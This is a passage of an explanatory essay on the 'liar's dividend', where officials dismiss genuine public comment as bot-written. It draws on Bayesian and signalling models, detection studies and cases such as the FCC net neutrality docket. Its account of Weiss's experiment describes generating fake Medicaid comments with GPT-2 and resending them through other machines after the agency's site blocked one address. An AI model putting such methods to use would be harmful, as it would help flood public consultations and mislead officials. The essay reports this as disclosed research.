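# The Liar's Dividend When Genuine Public Opinion Is Dismissed as Synthetic

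## What the liar's dividend is and what it means to call public opinion fake

Suppose a town council receives 5,000 emails against a plan for a new waste depot, and the chair tells the local paper that bots sent them. If residents in fact wrote the emails, the chair's false claim lets the council approve the depot without answering the people who object to it. This is an example of the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gets by falsely claiming that something genuine is fake. The benefit grows as convincing fakes become common. In 1970 the chair would have had to explain who typed all the letters, but most of the paper's readers now know that software can write 5,000 plausible emails in an afternoon.

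### Where the term comes from

Two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, coined the term "liar's dividend" in their work on deepfakes, which are realistic digital forgeries of a person's image, voice or actions. In *Deepfakes*, an essay of 21 February, Chesney and Citron (2018) warned that awareness of forged video would give people a "ready excuse to disregard unwelcome evidence". They introduced the name in the draft of a long law article, *Deep Fakes*, dated 14 July 2018, with the words "Hence the liar's dividend". The version that the California Law Review published in 2019 changed this to "what we call the liar's dividend".

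Chesney and Citron describe two ways that forgery can help a person escape a true accusation. The accused can fabricate evidence that contradicts it, which is risky because someone may expose the forgery. Or they can claim that a genuine recording is forged, which takes no technical skill. Chesney and Citron call the benefit of this second approach the liar's dividend. They note that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, since every warning about forged video makes a false claim of forgery a little easier to believe.

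*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts this as arithmetic. Take a recording that has no provenance record (signed data attached to a file that state where it came from and how it changed) and that a detector has passed as genuine. Let π be the share of recordings that listeners take to be forgeries, s the share of forgeries that the detector catches, f the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags, and c the share of genuine recordings that do carry a provenance record. Two groups of recordings then look alike to a listener. One is the forgeries that slip past the detector, a share F = π(1 − s) of all recordings. The other is the genuine recordings that nobody signed and that the detector passed, a share G = (1 − f)(1 − c)(1 − π). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the liar's dividend is the forgeries' part of the two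 groups together:

$$\text{liar's dividend} = \frac{F}{F + G}$$ Suppose nobody signs recordings, so that c is zero, and suppose the detector catches half of all forgeries and wrongly flags one genuine recording in twenty. If listeners think that 1 recording in 100 is a forgery, a person who denies a genuine one gets about half a percentage point of doubt. If they think it is 1 in 5, the same denial gets about 12 points. Neither the recording nor the detector has changed.

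Political scientists later used the idea to study accountability. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) write of "misinformation about misinformation" and distinguish two ways a politician might benefit from it, which they tested in survey experiments. The politician can invoke uncertainty, on the grounds that so many fakes are circulating, or rally core supporters against an enemy. The council chair could do either, by saying that nobody knows what is real any more or by telling supporters that outsiders are attacking the town.

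### From one recording to many people

In the original setting, the evidence concerns one person and can often be checked against something else. Chesney and Citron open their article with Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. A magazine video showed her tearing up a shooting target, and someone altered a still from it so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution. Fact-checkers could expose the alteration quickly, partly because the genuine picture was already in wide circulation. They could have used the same original to refute anyone who called the genuine picture a forgery.

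Five thousand emails have no single original to check them against. The chair is disputing how many are genuine, and no one resident can vouch for that number. If a woman brings her sent-mail folder to the next meeting, she proves that one email is genuine, and the chair can reply without contradiction that the other 4,999 are not. A large batch of messages also nearly always contains a few fakes, so the chair can truthfully say that some of the emails are fake and let listeners wrongly conclude that the opposition is fake. The person alleging forgery here is the one whose job is to listen to residents, whereas in a scandal it is the person whom the evidence embarrasses.

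In *Liars and Trolls and Bots Online*, the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris (2023) comes closest to working this out. He writes about "fake persons", meaning bots and human trolls that post under invented human identities. Such accounts can mislead people about public opinion even when everything they share is true, because they make a view look more popular than it is. People who know these accounts exist can easily dismiss the shares, likes and comments of real users, and Harris expects the temptation to be strongest when those users challenge their convictions. He also finds the same irony as Chesney and Citron. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US election, reached mainly small numbers of highly partisan voters. News reports about it reached enormous audiences and, Harris thinks, plausibly lowered their trust in the people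 they met online, though he does not measure this effect.

Lobbyists stand to gain as well as officials. Schneier on Security's *Grassroots bot campaigns are coming* (May 2021) warned that public commentary could become "completely discredited", which would strengthen the lobbyists who can at least prove who they are.

### Five questions inside one word

People who call a message fake rarely say which fault they mean. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected about nine million Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 in which one user accused another of being a bot. For each period, they identified the words used in contexts most similar to those of "bot". Up to 2016, these words included "software", "script" and "program". From 2017, they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and in most years also "paid", "russian" or "foreigner".

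The accused accounts changed too. Accounts that users called bots from 2017 onwards scored much lower on Botometer, a tool that rates how automated an account looks, and the number of accusers was hardly related to the score (a rank correlation of 0.08). The evidence covers only English, Botometer makes mistakes, and better-disguised bots would also score lower. In about a third of the cases, the accused tweet or account had vanished before the researchers collected the data, and some of those accounts may well have been bots that Twitter removed. The vocabulary is still informative, because users had come to use "bot" to refer to automation, stupidity, payment and nationality.

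For messages to a public body, five questions need separate answers:

- Does the named person exist?
- Did that person authorise the message?
- Did a human write the words?
- Did someone recruit or pay the person?
- Is a foreign state promoting the same view?

An audit of the 5,000 emails might find that software invented the senders of 300, that 200 carry the names of real residents who never heard of the campaign, and that 500 are repeats from people who had already written. That would leave 4,000 residents who each chose to object. There would still be 4,000 even if 2,500 of them had a chatbot draft the text, a rival depot firm phoned 1,000 of them and urged them to write, and foreign state accounts had been attacking the depot for weeks. Invented senders and stolen names add objections that no resident made, and repeat emails inflate the total even though each one is genuine. Chatbots,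 phone calls and foreign accounts don't change the number of objectors, though they may affect what it means.

Synthetic participation consists of messages to government, or public posts, presented as coming from people who do not exist or did not authorise them. Emails from invented senders or under stolen names are examples. A pseudonym alone does not make a message synthetic. Harris excludes from his category of fake persons anyone who posts under a pen name without pretending that it belongs to a real person, and an email from "Worried of Mill Lane" may come from a real resident.

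Steven J. Balla and colleagues use other labels in their report on US federal rulemaking, which is excerpted in The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*. They separate "malattributed" comments, which carry the names of people who did not submit them, from computer-generated comments and from mass comment campaigns, which are organised efforts that lead many people to send an agency the same or similar comments. Only the "malattributed" label is enough on its own to show that a comment should not count, because a computer-generated comment may come from nobody or from a resident who used software for help.

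That resident has sent an AI-assisted message, which a real person chose to send and software helped write. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) objects to equating synthetic content with disinformation because doing so confuses form with intent and draws attention away from the people behind the content and what they meant to do. The argument also applies to letters, since machine-like prose is a feature of the wording and the council wants to know about the resident.

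Recruitment is harder to set aside. Astroturfing is a campaign that hides its sponsor in order to look like spontaneous public support or opposition. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) repeats, without vouching for it, a story that traces the word to the Texas senator Lloyd Bentsen. In 1985 he received a heap of letters against his plan to raise alcohol taxes and dismissed them as "generated mail". The liquor lobby may have written and posted the letters itself, paid others to do so, or drafted letters that citizens signed and sent. In that last case, each letter represented a citizen, and Bentsen's phrase was unfair to them even if it was right about the drafting. Alloing and colleagues judge a campaign on two scales, the authenticity of the public and the sincerity of the sponsor, because a campaign with a hidden sponsor can still involve real people.

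A man who takes money to oppose a depot he does not care about has misreported his own opinion, and so has a neighbour who signs to keep the peace. A count of letters can't identify either of them, because it records only how many people were willing to put their names to a view. Payment is still a good reason to doubt how much the paid signers meant it.

The hardest case for this reasoning is what Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) call cyborg propaganda in *Puppets or partners?*. A campaign's app sends out a directive, software writes a different post for each member in that member's own style, and real people publish the posts from their own verified accounts with a couple of taps. One such product, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Because the people are real, Kunst and colleagues argue that the deception is about where the apparent sentiment came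 from and how independent it was. A council that received 5,000 emails produced this way and assumed that each person had independently decided to write would badly overestimate the strength of feeling, though it would be right about how many people had put their names to them. The paper also considers the more positive view that these apps let ordinary citizens pool their influence against richer interests.

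Foreign amplification is a foreign state's covert or open promotion of a view that domestic citizens may already hold. It affects the apparent number of people who hold that view in the same way. Facebook groups set up by the Internet Research Agency once organised two competing protests at the same Islamic centre in Houston. The organisers were fake personas, but anyone who turned up on either side was a real person.

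A tool can therefore settle one of the five questions and be useless for the rest. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, and it need not reveal who that person is. It can help show whether senders are invented or are sending repeatedly, but not whether a lobbyist phoned the holder the week before.

### Honest discounting, sincere error and opportunistic dismissal

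An official can decline to take 5,000 emails at face value without lying. Honest discounting means giving a message less weight because its origin is uncertain, under a rule that applies equally to all sides. If a council chair announces before reading any emails that the council will count only those with an address in the district, and then applies the same rule to emails that support the chair's side, that is honest discounting, even though it excludes some genuine opinion. An equal rule can still have unequal effects. Counting identical letters as one hurts a tenants' group that hands out a template far more than a firm whose lawyers write from scratch, so people can reasonably dispute the rule while accepting that the chair applied it fairly.

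An official makes a sincere error when they believe, on some evidence, that genuine messages are fake. The evidence can look credible, as when hundreds of emails arrive within an hour and share whole sentences. A residents' association that sends all its members a template at once will produce the same pattern.

People can also publicly blame someone for suspicious posts before there is proof, as in an Australian episode that Lawfare recounts. Some odd tweets at first looked to critics like a paid effort by Senator Reynolds, of the right-wing Liberal Party, and a small left-wing outlet offered $5,000 to anyone who could prove who was coordinating and paying for them. Within two days the tweets were national news, and many headlines and expert comments now hinted at a "foreign actor". Everyone involved may have been sincere, but the reward offer assumed that someone was paying for the tweets,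 and nobody had identified who.

Opportunistic dismissal means calling unwelcome opinion fake without adequate evidence, or while applying a looser test to welcome opinion. The definition is based on conduct because outsiders can seldom prove what the chair privately believed. They can, however, ask to see the evidence, check whether the 400 emails in favour of the depot got the same scrutiny, and watch how the chair responds if a reporter rings thirty of the senders and finds that all are residents. A chair who made an honest mistake would have good reason to withdraw the claim at that point.

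None of these categories exactly matches the liar's dividend. A chair who sincerely mistakes genuine emails for fake ones isn't lying but gets the same benefit as a liar, since the depot goes through either way. A chair who blames bots without checking may happen to be right. In that case there is no dividend, because the emails were fake, but the dismissal was still opportunistic because the chair would have said the same about genuine ones.

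## What officials can infer from letters and comments, and how cheap text weakens the inference

Officials pay attention to letters partly because they take effort to write. Suppose a letter opposing a waste depot takes an hour to write and post. A council that receives 5,000 of them can conclude that 5,000 people cared enough to give up an hour. If an app lets residents object with two taps, 5,000 emails show only that 5,000 people cared enough to tap twice. If a firm can send all the emails in an afternoon, they may show only that somebody hired the firm.

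Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, says in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public engagement has always involved "some friction, some effort". He says AI can bring the effort to zero, and asks, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

Even before AI, mail was a poor guide to how many people hold a view. In written testimony to a US House committee, Neblo (2025) reported that about 22% of American adults said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. Because people overstate their civic activity, Neblo puts the true figure at about one in seven. Education is among the most consistent predictors of who gets involved. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026) cites research on 115 California cities, which found that people who spoke at public hearings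 were also older, whiter, more male and more likely to own a home than their neighbours. A council can reasonably treat a large number of letters as evidence of strong feeling among the kind of people who write letters.

### Lohmann's model of costly action

The standard formal treatment is a signalling model, which describes mathematically how one party infers hidden information from another's behaviour when that behaviour takes effort or money. In Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), citizens hold private information relevant to a policy, and a leader sees only how many of them act. One more letter rarely changes the outcome, so a selfish citizen has a reason to leave the writing to others, but Lohmann proves that some will still act.

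The leader can't rely on the raw turnout. Some extremists act whatever their private information, to push the leader their way. Other extremists stay at home and hope that the leader decides in ignorance. Moderates who are nearly indifferent don't act. Only the activist moderates, who care enough to act but whose action depends on what they know, give the leader information. So the leader estimates how many extremists are in the crowd, subtracts them, and changes the policy if the number left exceeds a threshold.

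In the depot example, the chair knows from experience that about 1,000 people in the district object to every building project. The chair therefore counts 4,000 of the 5,000 letters as informative, and if the threshold is 3,000, the council drops the plan. In Lohmann's model, officials normally discount some letters even when every letter is genuine. A leader should respond only to the part of a protest that exceeds what the usual objectors could mount.

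Lohmann was writing before language models, which let extremists send many messages each. Indifferent people may also join in because it takes them no effort. The chair no longer knows whether to subtract 1,000 objections, which leaves 4,000 informative ones, or 4,500, which leaves 500. The threshold lies between those two results, so a chair who wants the depot can choose the larger subtraction and justify it as caution. Lohmann also assumes that the leader wants to learn what citizens know, which isn't true of a chair who has already decided.

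### How a false claim of fakery works in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, which the previous section applied to a single recording, also works for a flood of mail. Let H be the hypothesis that opposition to the depot is widespread, and M the arrival of a flood of mail against it. Then

$$P(H\mid M)=\frac{P(M\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(M\mid H)\,P(H)+P(M\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

Take a councillor who has not yet made up their mind. The numbers are hypothetical. Before any mail arrives, the councillor puts the chance of widespread opposition at 0.3. If opposition is widespread, a flood has probability 0.8. If it isn't, a flood has probability 0.05, since few people write letters about something that doesn't bother them. After the flood, the councillor should believe that opposition is widespread with probability

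$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.05}=\frac{0.24}{0.275}\approx 0.87$$

Now suppose that forgery is easy, and the councillor raises the chance of a flood without real opposition from 0.05 to 0.40. The denominator becomes 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52, and the answer falls to about 0.46. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Chance of a flood without real opposition | Chance that opposition is widespread, given the flood |
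| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 |

In the last row a flood is equally likely either way, and the councillor is back at 0.3, having learned nothing.

When the chair falsely blames bots, the claim raises the councillor's estimate of how likely such a flood of emails would be in a town where hardly anyone minds the depot (the left-hand column). The chair doesn't have to prove that anyone forged these emails. A councillor who votes against the plan whenever opposition seems more likely than not will switch sides once that estimate passes about 0.34, even though residents wrote all the emails.

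Forgers may also send mail to a town that is already angry, but this changes the result little. If they are equally likely to target angry and calm towns, and do so often enough to raise the chance of a flood of mail in a calm town from 0.05 to 0.40, the chance in an angry town rises only from 0.8 to about 0.87, because a flood was already likely there. The probability that the town is angry, given a flood, is then 0.48 instead of 0.46.

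Forgery also makes the absence of a flood less informative. *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995) treats abstentions, as well as actions, as information for the policymaker. With the original numbers, a councillor who sees no flood should lower their estimate of the chance of widespread opposition from 0.3 to about 0.08. With the higher forgery figure, the estimate falls only to about 0.13.

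If forged floods really are that common, the councillor should lower the estimate from 0.87 to 0.46, and genuine letter-writers lose influence because of the forgers. A liar's dividend arises instead when someone persuades the councillor that forgery is more common than it is, or uses a true general rate to discredit a batch they know is genuine.

### Kreps and Kriner's experiment with GPT-3

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether machine-written letters could pass as constituents' mail, a study they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote a left-wing and a right-wing email on each of six issues (gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes). Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, adds that the researchers trained GPT-3, a forerunner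 of the models behind ChatGPT, on those 12 emails and generated 100 new ones for each position. A program then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to roughly 7,200 state legislators.

Legislators answered 17.3% of the student-written emails and 15.4% of the machine-written ones. The gap of about 2 percentage points was small but statistically significant. Response rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy. On education, the machine-written emails got slightly more responses, but the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, legislators answered the machine-written emails less often, by about 4 percentage points.

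Kreps and Kriner took a reply as a sign that the office found the email credible. That is a rough measure, since more than four in five of both the machine-written and the student-written emails got no reply, and an office may ignore an email because it is suspicious or because it is busy. The students wrote on request, on both sides of each issue, so neither set came from constituents who held the views in them. Offices treated the two sets almost alike, but the experiment did not test whether large numbers of such emails would change a vote.

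Some of the GPT-3 letters contained mistakes that revealed their origin. One began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father". Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* quotes a legislator who replied by asking whether Rebecca was the right name, agreeing with the letter about guns and requesting a face-to-face meeting. Another letter, from a self-described rifle owner and hunter, drifted from its argument. Better models have largely eliminated such mistakes. Legislators also told the researchers that they looked for local detail, and some had districts so small that they could spot a fake letter by the sender's name. Checking names works however well the software writes, unless a campaign uses the names of real residents.

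Kreps was fairly relaxed about the result. She told Blackwood that the move from paper letters to email was arguably a bigger change than the move from boilerplate templates to GPT-3, and that institutions had adapted to email.

### How well people recognise AI text now

The models of 2026 write far better than GPT-3, and people are bad at recognizing their writing. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested whether people could tell AI-generated content from human work. Seventeen studies, with 2,285 participants, reported no confidence that people did better than chance, while six, with 916 participants, concluded that people could tell. Ramos calculated 24 accuracy estimates for text, and only two were clearly above 50%. One came from a study in which Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of a story 66% of the time. The other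 came from a study of only 21 participants, in which women who knew that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, against 52% for women without the warning.

The count of two is a little low, because Ramos based each margin of error on the number of judges, so a study with very few judges can't pass the test however well they do. In one such study, two experienced raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Staff who read constituent mail all day might become that accurate, but none of the 30 studies tested them, or any other officials, on letters from the public.

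False alarms matter more here than missed fakes. In one study from the review, Fiedler and Döpke asked 63 university lecturers to judge whether excerpts of academic writing were by humans or AI. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, so they mistook 36% of the human texts for AI. A council clerk with the same error rate would mark 1,800 of 5,000 genuine emails as machine-written.

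Some politicians are much more confident than this evidence warrants. In *arguing with the machine*, a post about constituent mail, the American legislator McCabe calls machine-written political prose "recognizable on sight". The signs listed include evenly balanced paragraphs, long lists of numbered demands, and vocabulary that doesn't fit the named author's education or background. These signs may well identify heavy chatbot users, but the last is risky because a legislator who relies on it will tend to disbelieve a fluent letter from anyone they assume to be poorly schooled.

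Even if a council somehow knew that all 5,000 emails were AI-assisted messages from real residents, it would have trouble judging how strongly each resident felt. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. One of three AI models then wrote a version for each participant, who could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the draft only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. More than 10,000 other people then rated both versions without knowing which was which.

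Readers rated the writers of the AI versions as more confident (by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale), more extreme (by 4.5 points) and less angry (by 3.7 points). They were also much more likely to think the writers were educated and had high incomes. The AI versions resembled one another more than people's own paragraphs did, partly because the software helped weak writers most. People who seemed unsure in their own paragraphs gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, compared with fewer than 3 for people who already sounded sure. An official reading such letters would find it harder to tell a resident who is extremely upset about the depot from one who is mildly against it.

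The distortion was largest, averaging about 10 points, when the model had only a number or a few bullet points. It fell to between 5 and 6 points when the model had the writer's full paragraph. Campaign tools that ask supporters for little more than a yes or no are closer to the first case, so their letters are probably even weaker evidence of how strongly supporters feel.

Labeling text as AI-generated doesn't fix this problem. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read an AI-generated message about one of four policies. The researchers told some of them that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive. That is reasonable, because a sound argument against a depot is equally sound whoever wrote it. But the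 experiment did not address whether a message is evidence that a resident objects to the depot.

### How officials discounted mail before AI

Officials were already inclined to see unwelcome mail as manufactured. In *How Politicians Discount the Opinions of Constituents with Whom They Disagree*, Butler and Dynes (2015) showed U.S. state legislators and municipal officials a letter that appeared to come from a constituent. Half of them, chosen at random, read a letter that supported their position, and the rest read one that opposed it. Those who read the opposing letter were less likely to think that the writer understood the issue or held the view strongly, and more likely to think that the letter was a form letter from an interest group. They rated the writer's knowledge lower on both partisan and nonpartisan issues.

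Officials may be partly justified in discounting letters they disagree with. An official who has studied an issue for years may reasonably suspect that people who disagree have missed something, and one who believes that most residents share their view may reasonably suspect that a campaign is behind an opposing letter. But officials often form that belief about residents by reading their mail. If they have been setting aside unwelcome letters as campaign products, the remaining letters will keep confirming it.

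In the Bayes example, such an official might put the chance of a flood of letters without real support at 0.05 when the letters are welcome and at 0.40 when they aren't. The same flood would then imply a 0.87 or 0.46 probability of real support, and the official may never notice the double standard. In a second experiment, Butler and Dynes asked ordinary American adults to explain their position on an issue, which made them much more likely to discount opposing opinions. Politicians explain their positions constantly. A chair who tells a newspaper that bots wrote the emails may therefore be expressing a sincere prejudice, though the double standard still makes the dismissal opportunistic.

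In the experiment, officials judged one hypothetical letter in an online survey, so it provides little evidence of how they handle a real inbox. Research on the US Congress fills part of that gap, because congressional offices have dealt with mass campaigns for decades. According to *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, staff estimate that at least 66% of incoming messages are form emails, which an organisation writes and supporters sign. The Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* reports a clear trend of identical emails becoming less effective. *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* concludes that constituent contact of all kinds rarely influences policy, and that offices use it to track rough sentiment.

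Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* describes research in which most interviewees found form letters annoying, but some offices gave them the same weight as personal messages in their tallies. A form email from a constituent also ranked above a personal letter from someone outside the district. These offices seem to discount form letters in a crude but honest way, adding each one to a tally, while a personal letter might get some thought.

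That system depends on staff recognizing which messages came from a template, which was easy when the wording was identical. Language models can write a different letter for each of 5,000 supporters, so staff who used to put the whole batch in one pile would now have to judge each letter separately, with the accuracy that Ramos reports. They may mistake a campaign for 5,000 people writing independently, or start to suspect well-written personal letters.

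A large volume of messages that officials can't interpret may still prompt them to investigate an issue. Rasmusen (1993) argued that even a message with no content except "I want to change your mind" can work if it leads a politician to take an issue more seriously and look into it independently. Kreps and Kriner similarly suggest that legislators give less weight to the volume of text and rely more on district polls and town meetings, although the people who come to meetings are themselves an unusual group.

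### Whether officials now discount mail they suspect is AI-written

Nobody appears to have published a survey or experiment in 2025 or 2026 that tests whether officials give a message less weight because they suspect that AI wrote it. Some related evidence suggests that they have become warier. *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (2024) reports on a survey of local government managers by ICMA, a professional association for them, which received 635 responses in April and May 2024. ICMA asked the managers to choose up to three urgent implications of AI from a list of worries. About 70% picked disinformation that illegitimately affects public policy, the most common choice. ICMA didn't ask what they did with residents' emails.

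Local officials' trust in residents has also fallen, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. In the Michigan Public Policy Survey's *Local Elected Officials Trust In Residents Drops; Trust In Democracy Holds Fast*, 40% of the state's local officials said in spring 2025 that they trusted residents nearly always or most of the time, down from 65% in 2020. Officials who already doubt the public are presumably easier to convince that a large volume of mail is fake.

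Some public bodies have changed how they accept messages, mainly because of the workload. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which hears appeals over requests for environmental information, now takes appeals only by web form or post. Officials complained about long AI-generated submissions containing errors, although one admitted that the office hadn't seen many yet. Another worried that some people would struggle with the form. These are legal appeals with a €50 fee, so the office wasn't deciding whether an opinion was genuine. In Wales, Thomas's *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (2026) describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council.

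McCabe comes closest to an open policy of discounting. McCabe will keep answering email, including from people who strongly disagree, but refuses to treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as genuine engagement with constituents. This discounting would be honest if McCabe applied it equally to friends and opponents. It would also affect some residents who wrote every word themselves, because McCabe judges messages by their style.

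Residents may also contact officials less. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, planned a survey experiment on whether learning about AI-written political email makes Americans less likely to contact their representatives, or less confident that anyone values what they send. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told Planning Magazine that AI comments make all comments less credible, and that the guardrails agencies add in response will discourage people from taking part. If an inbox holds 4,000 genuine emails and 500 forged ones, one in nine is forged. If half the genuine writers give up, the share rises to one in five with the same number of forgeries.

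## Documented floods of fake or disputed comments

People are more likely to believe a false claim that bots sent 5,000 emails if they remember a case of real fakery, and the United States has had several since 2017. Investigators usually proved less in these cases than people remember. They establish that some messages carried the names of people who never approved them, and others then conclude that the whole batch was fake, or that AI wrote it and swung the decision.

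### The net neutrality docket of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications in the United States, invited comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received a record of more than 22 million comments, and in December the commissioners voted 3–2 for repeal. In May 2021 the office of New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, published an investigation that found nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

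Fake comments came from both sides of the repeal debate. Broadband for America, a coalition of major internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The coalition hired six lead generators, firms that collect consumers' contact details, to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards. Common Dreams (2021) quotes James's office as saying that nearly all of them "simply fabricated consumers' responses". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021), they copied names and addresses they already held, and one used details that hackers had stolen and posted online.

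About 9.3 million other fake comments supported keeping the net neutrality rules, mostly under invented names. One college student in California apparently sent about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

James's office found that the campaign's organisers had ignored red flags and hidden the industry's role. It found no evidence that the broadband companies that funded the campaign knew directly of the fraud, and so it did not find that they had broken New York law. Three of the lead generators (Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media) agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

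Researchers had noticed the fakes years earlier because the wording was so repetitive. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, describes how the data scientist Jeff Kao analyzed one campaign of 1.3 million comments. Its software built each sentence from interchangeable phrases, so a comment might open with "I strongly", "I want to" or "I'd like to". A sentence with eight such slots and three options for each has 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. The versions look different individually, but the pattern is obvious when thousands are compared. At least ten comments were filed under the name Elvis Presley, and twenty duplication campaigns accounted for 17 million of all the comments filed.

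Repeated wording is an imperfect test of fakery, though. The text analysis found only about 800,000 comments that looked unique and authentic, and by some estimates more than 99% of those opposed repeal. James's office, which investigated the senders as well as the wording, left more than four million that it did not count as fake. Many of the additional three million or more probably came from real people who had signed a form letter, and an agency that equated repeated wording with forgery would have discarded them. The early text analysis was also misleading about the two sides. Weiss, writing before James's office published its count, described the fakes as overwhelmingly pro-repeal and estimated that only 5 million comments of any kind opposed repeal. That can't be right if 9.3 million fake comments opposed it.

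### Weiss's machine-written Medicaid comments

According to Schneier on Security, the FCC scheme was detected because it was "relatively crude". Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, had already tested comments that did not share a template. In October 2019 the federal agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, was taking comments on Idaho's plan to add work requirements. Weiss took 18,896 comments that people had sent about similar plans in 17 other states, swapped in Idaho's place names, and used them to train the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released that year. The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read about 2,000, kept the 1,001 most coherent, and had a program submit them over four days.

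Weiss's 1,001 comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the agency received. The website started blocking Weiss's computer after 897 of them, presumably because so many came from one address, but the program sent the rest through machines in Seattle and Frankfurt. Several comments described invented lives, including that of a social worker with 35 years of experience. When the comment period closed, Weiss told the agency about the comments and withdrew them all. The exercise, apart from the survey that followed, would have cost less than $100.

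For the survey, 108 online workers sorted real and generated comments after passing a screening test with easier examples. Weiss offered a bonus for accuracy, but the workers were right only 49.63% of the time, about what guessing would produce. They labelled 67% of the human comments and 69% of the machine comments as human. If the agency had relied on their judgments, it would have dismissed about a third of the real comments. The workers tended to suspect comments with typing errors or stray punctuation, and a few real people had left the words "[Insert Comment Here]" in their text.

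The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-2 was weak enough that Weiss had to discard about half its output by hand, and readers spent under 14 seconds on each comment, less than a careful official might. Current models don't need that filtering, and the newer studies Ramos reviewed give little reason to think people's ability to detect generated text has kept pace. The agency's one useful clue was the IP address, which is unrelated to the comment's content and easy for a sender to change.

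### The South Coast air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. After nearly two years of work, its staff proposed two rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. Residents could still have bought gas appliances. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Its agenda items normally attract fewer than ten comments, but more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules arrived before the board met on 6 June 2025. The board rejected the proposal 7–5.

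The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that sells advocacy software and calls itself AI-powered. Government Technology reprinted the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the gas utility that opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

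Klink and CiviClick describe the campaign as recruitment. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database, which would mean about one in 25 sent a message. Klink said the campaign told residents about costs the agency had failed to explain and made it easy for them to write to the board. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules.

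Some of the emails made agency staff suspicious. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several others came from a single CiviClick address but looked as if different people had sent them. Neither oddity proves impersonation, since a careless template could explain the misplaced thanks, and software that sends mail on behalf of its users might well send it all from one address. To check, staff wrote to 172 of the people named on the emails and asked whether they had sent or approved them. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they had no knowledge of the letters.

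### What three denials in five replies can show

Unless all three people had forgotten, their denials prove that the batch contained messages nobody had authorised. How many is a different matter. Suppose for a moment that the five replies are a random draw from all 20,000 emails, and let p be the share of named senders who would deny writing. The exact 95% confidence interval starts at the value of p for which three or more denials would be a 2.5% fluke, and ends at the value for which three or fewer would be:

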